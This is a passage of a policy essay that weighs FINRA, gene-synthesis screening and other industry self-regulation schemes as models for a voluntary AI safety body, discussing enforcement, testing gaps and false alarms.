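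Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA's examiners can demand a firm's records and question its staff. If they find a breach, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and an expelled firm usually can no longer do business with the public. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that still objects can go to court.

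A purely voluntary AI body would lack almost all of this. A developer could refuse to join, or leave after a bad result, and keep selling its models. The body could see only what the developer agreed to show it. Developers currently give outsiders access under nondisclosure agreements, one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026). The body could write fines into its membership contract, but a firm could escape future fines by resigning. No public agency would have to approve its rules or hear appeals.

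Having few members also makes expulsion harder. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so the fees it loses by expelling one are negligible. An AI body with five members would lose a fifth of its membership by expelling one, and perhaps its insight into one of the most dangerous models in the world.

Demis Hassabis's original proposal would have removed some of these weaknesses. Developers would at first have submitted models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and testing would later have become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Without that requirement, SAFA would resemble FINRA mainly in how it raises money.

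The Council also saw problems in copying FINRA. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but those representatives can have conflicts of interest too. The Council wanted industry money kept away from whoever decides what "safe" means, and suggested spending it on shared testing tools instead. SAFA could easily adopt this safeguard. FINRA has also never had to handle examination results that were valuable to foreign spies, as a report on a model's hacking ability might be.

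Even examiners with legal powers may look in the wrong place. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but missed his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business that FINRA said was outside its authority. An AI body that tested only models on sale could miss a more powerful one that a developer was using internally.

A voluntary scheme under the SEC did much worse. In 2004 the agency began letting the largest investment banks opt to assess their own risks. It ended the scheme in 2008, after Bear Stearns and other banks had badly underestimated the danger of their mortgage investments. The SEC's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed". FINRA's effect is hard to measure because membership is compulsory, which leaves few similar firms outside it to compare with its members.

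### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem much like that of AI developers, because a few customers could use an ordinary commercial product to cause a catastrophe. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), traces much of the early concern to 2006, when a Guardian reporter ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. Such fragments are generally harmless, but a skilled person might use them to reconstruct a virus.

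In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* describes how each company compares the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens. The companies also check who the customer is. The US Department of Health and Human Services published its own voluntary guidance in 2010. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), that guidance had expanded by 2025 to also address the people who use the DNA.

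The government has tried to strengthen screening through research funding. In 2024 the White House told federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. Such rules could give companies a commercial reason to screen, but they do not affect customers who pay with private money.

In IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founding companies estimated that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The market has changed a great deal since that estimate, which they made at the launch. Even 80% would give less protection than it appears to, because a determined buyer can keep trying companies until one accepts the order. AI has the same weakness, since an attacker can choose the capable model with the worst safeguards.

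It is hard to tell how well the screening works, because biological dangers vary so much and experts do not always agree on which sequences are dangerous. If two screening tools classify a borderline sequence differently, someone has to decide which is wrong. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how a working group from the consortium built a prototype set of sequences for testing the screening.

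Tests have nevertheless found serious gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had sent them fragments of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. No American law required the companies to screen such orders. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught on average about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Such tests can improve a shared standard quickly if the testers tell the makers before they tell the public.

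A screening tool also has to avoid too many false alarms. Suppose one order in 100,000 is dangerous and the tool wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 1,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one, and they might start approving flagged orders without much thought. A company that screens carefully pays for those reviews and annoys some customers, while a competitor that doesn't screen can deliver sooner and charge less. AI developers face the same problem when their filters block legitimate biologists.

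### What separates the stronger schemes from the weaker ones

The clearest difference is what a firm loses if it fails or walks away. A nuclear company could lose its insurance, a broker its right to trade, and a shop its ability to take cards. A chemical company in the 1990s risked little more than an awkward meeting. In nuclear power and brokerage, a public regulator backed the industry's own body. The card networks could enforce their rules without one because shops could hardly do without cards. An AI body would need similar backing from governments, insurers, cloud companies or large customers, since its members have little they can credibly threaten one another with.

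Heavy penalties are not enough if the checks are poor. The card standard has some of the harshest penalties of the five, but most companies still failed to comply fully in 2019. It also seems to matter what the checkers examine. INPO's inspectors watched people run a plant, while the chemical industry's auditors examined management systems. For AI, that favours attacking a model's safeguards over confirming that its developer has a policy on them.

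Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, drew similar conclusions from research on many programmes. He wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. The chemical companies always had plenty of meetings to discuss their codes. The outside checks they added in 2005 had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents, so impartial checks may do little by themselves.

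Five well-known schemes cannot prove any of this, and a different selection might give another impression. The Deepwater Horizon commission described how American power companies adopted a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash after political opposition had blocked regulation. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. A reader who started with that case instead of INPO might be more doubtful about voluntary standards.

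The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Nuclear power had a strict regulator, a shared insurer, few companies, little competition and a recent accident that had caused widespread alarm. Any of these could explain why its plants became safer, and so could better technology. Companies already determined to improve may also have been more willing to accept tough inspections, in which case the inspections would get credit for the companies' own efforts.

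The best statistical evidence on these schemes comes from one of the weaker ones, in the chemical industry. Researchers could compare members with non-members there because joining was optional and the government published emissions from both. They cannot do the same for INPO or FINRA, whose members have no real choice about joining, so the case for these stronger schemes rests mostly on their history. An AI body could improve on this by measuring how well every developer's safeguards hold up, including those of developers that don't join, before it starts work and again afterwards. With so few frontier developers, though, any difference found by even a careful comparison could easily be due to chance.
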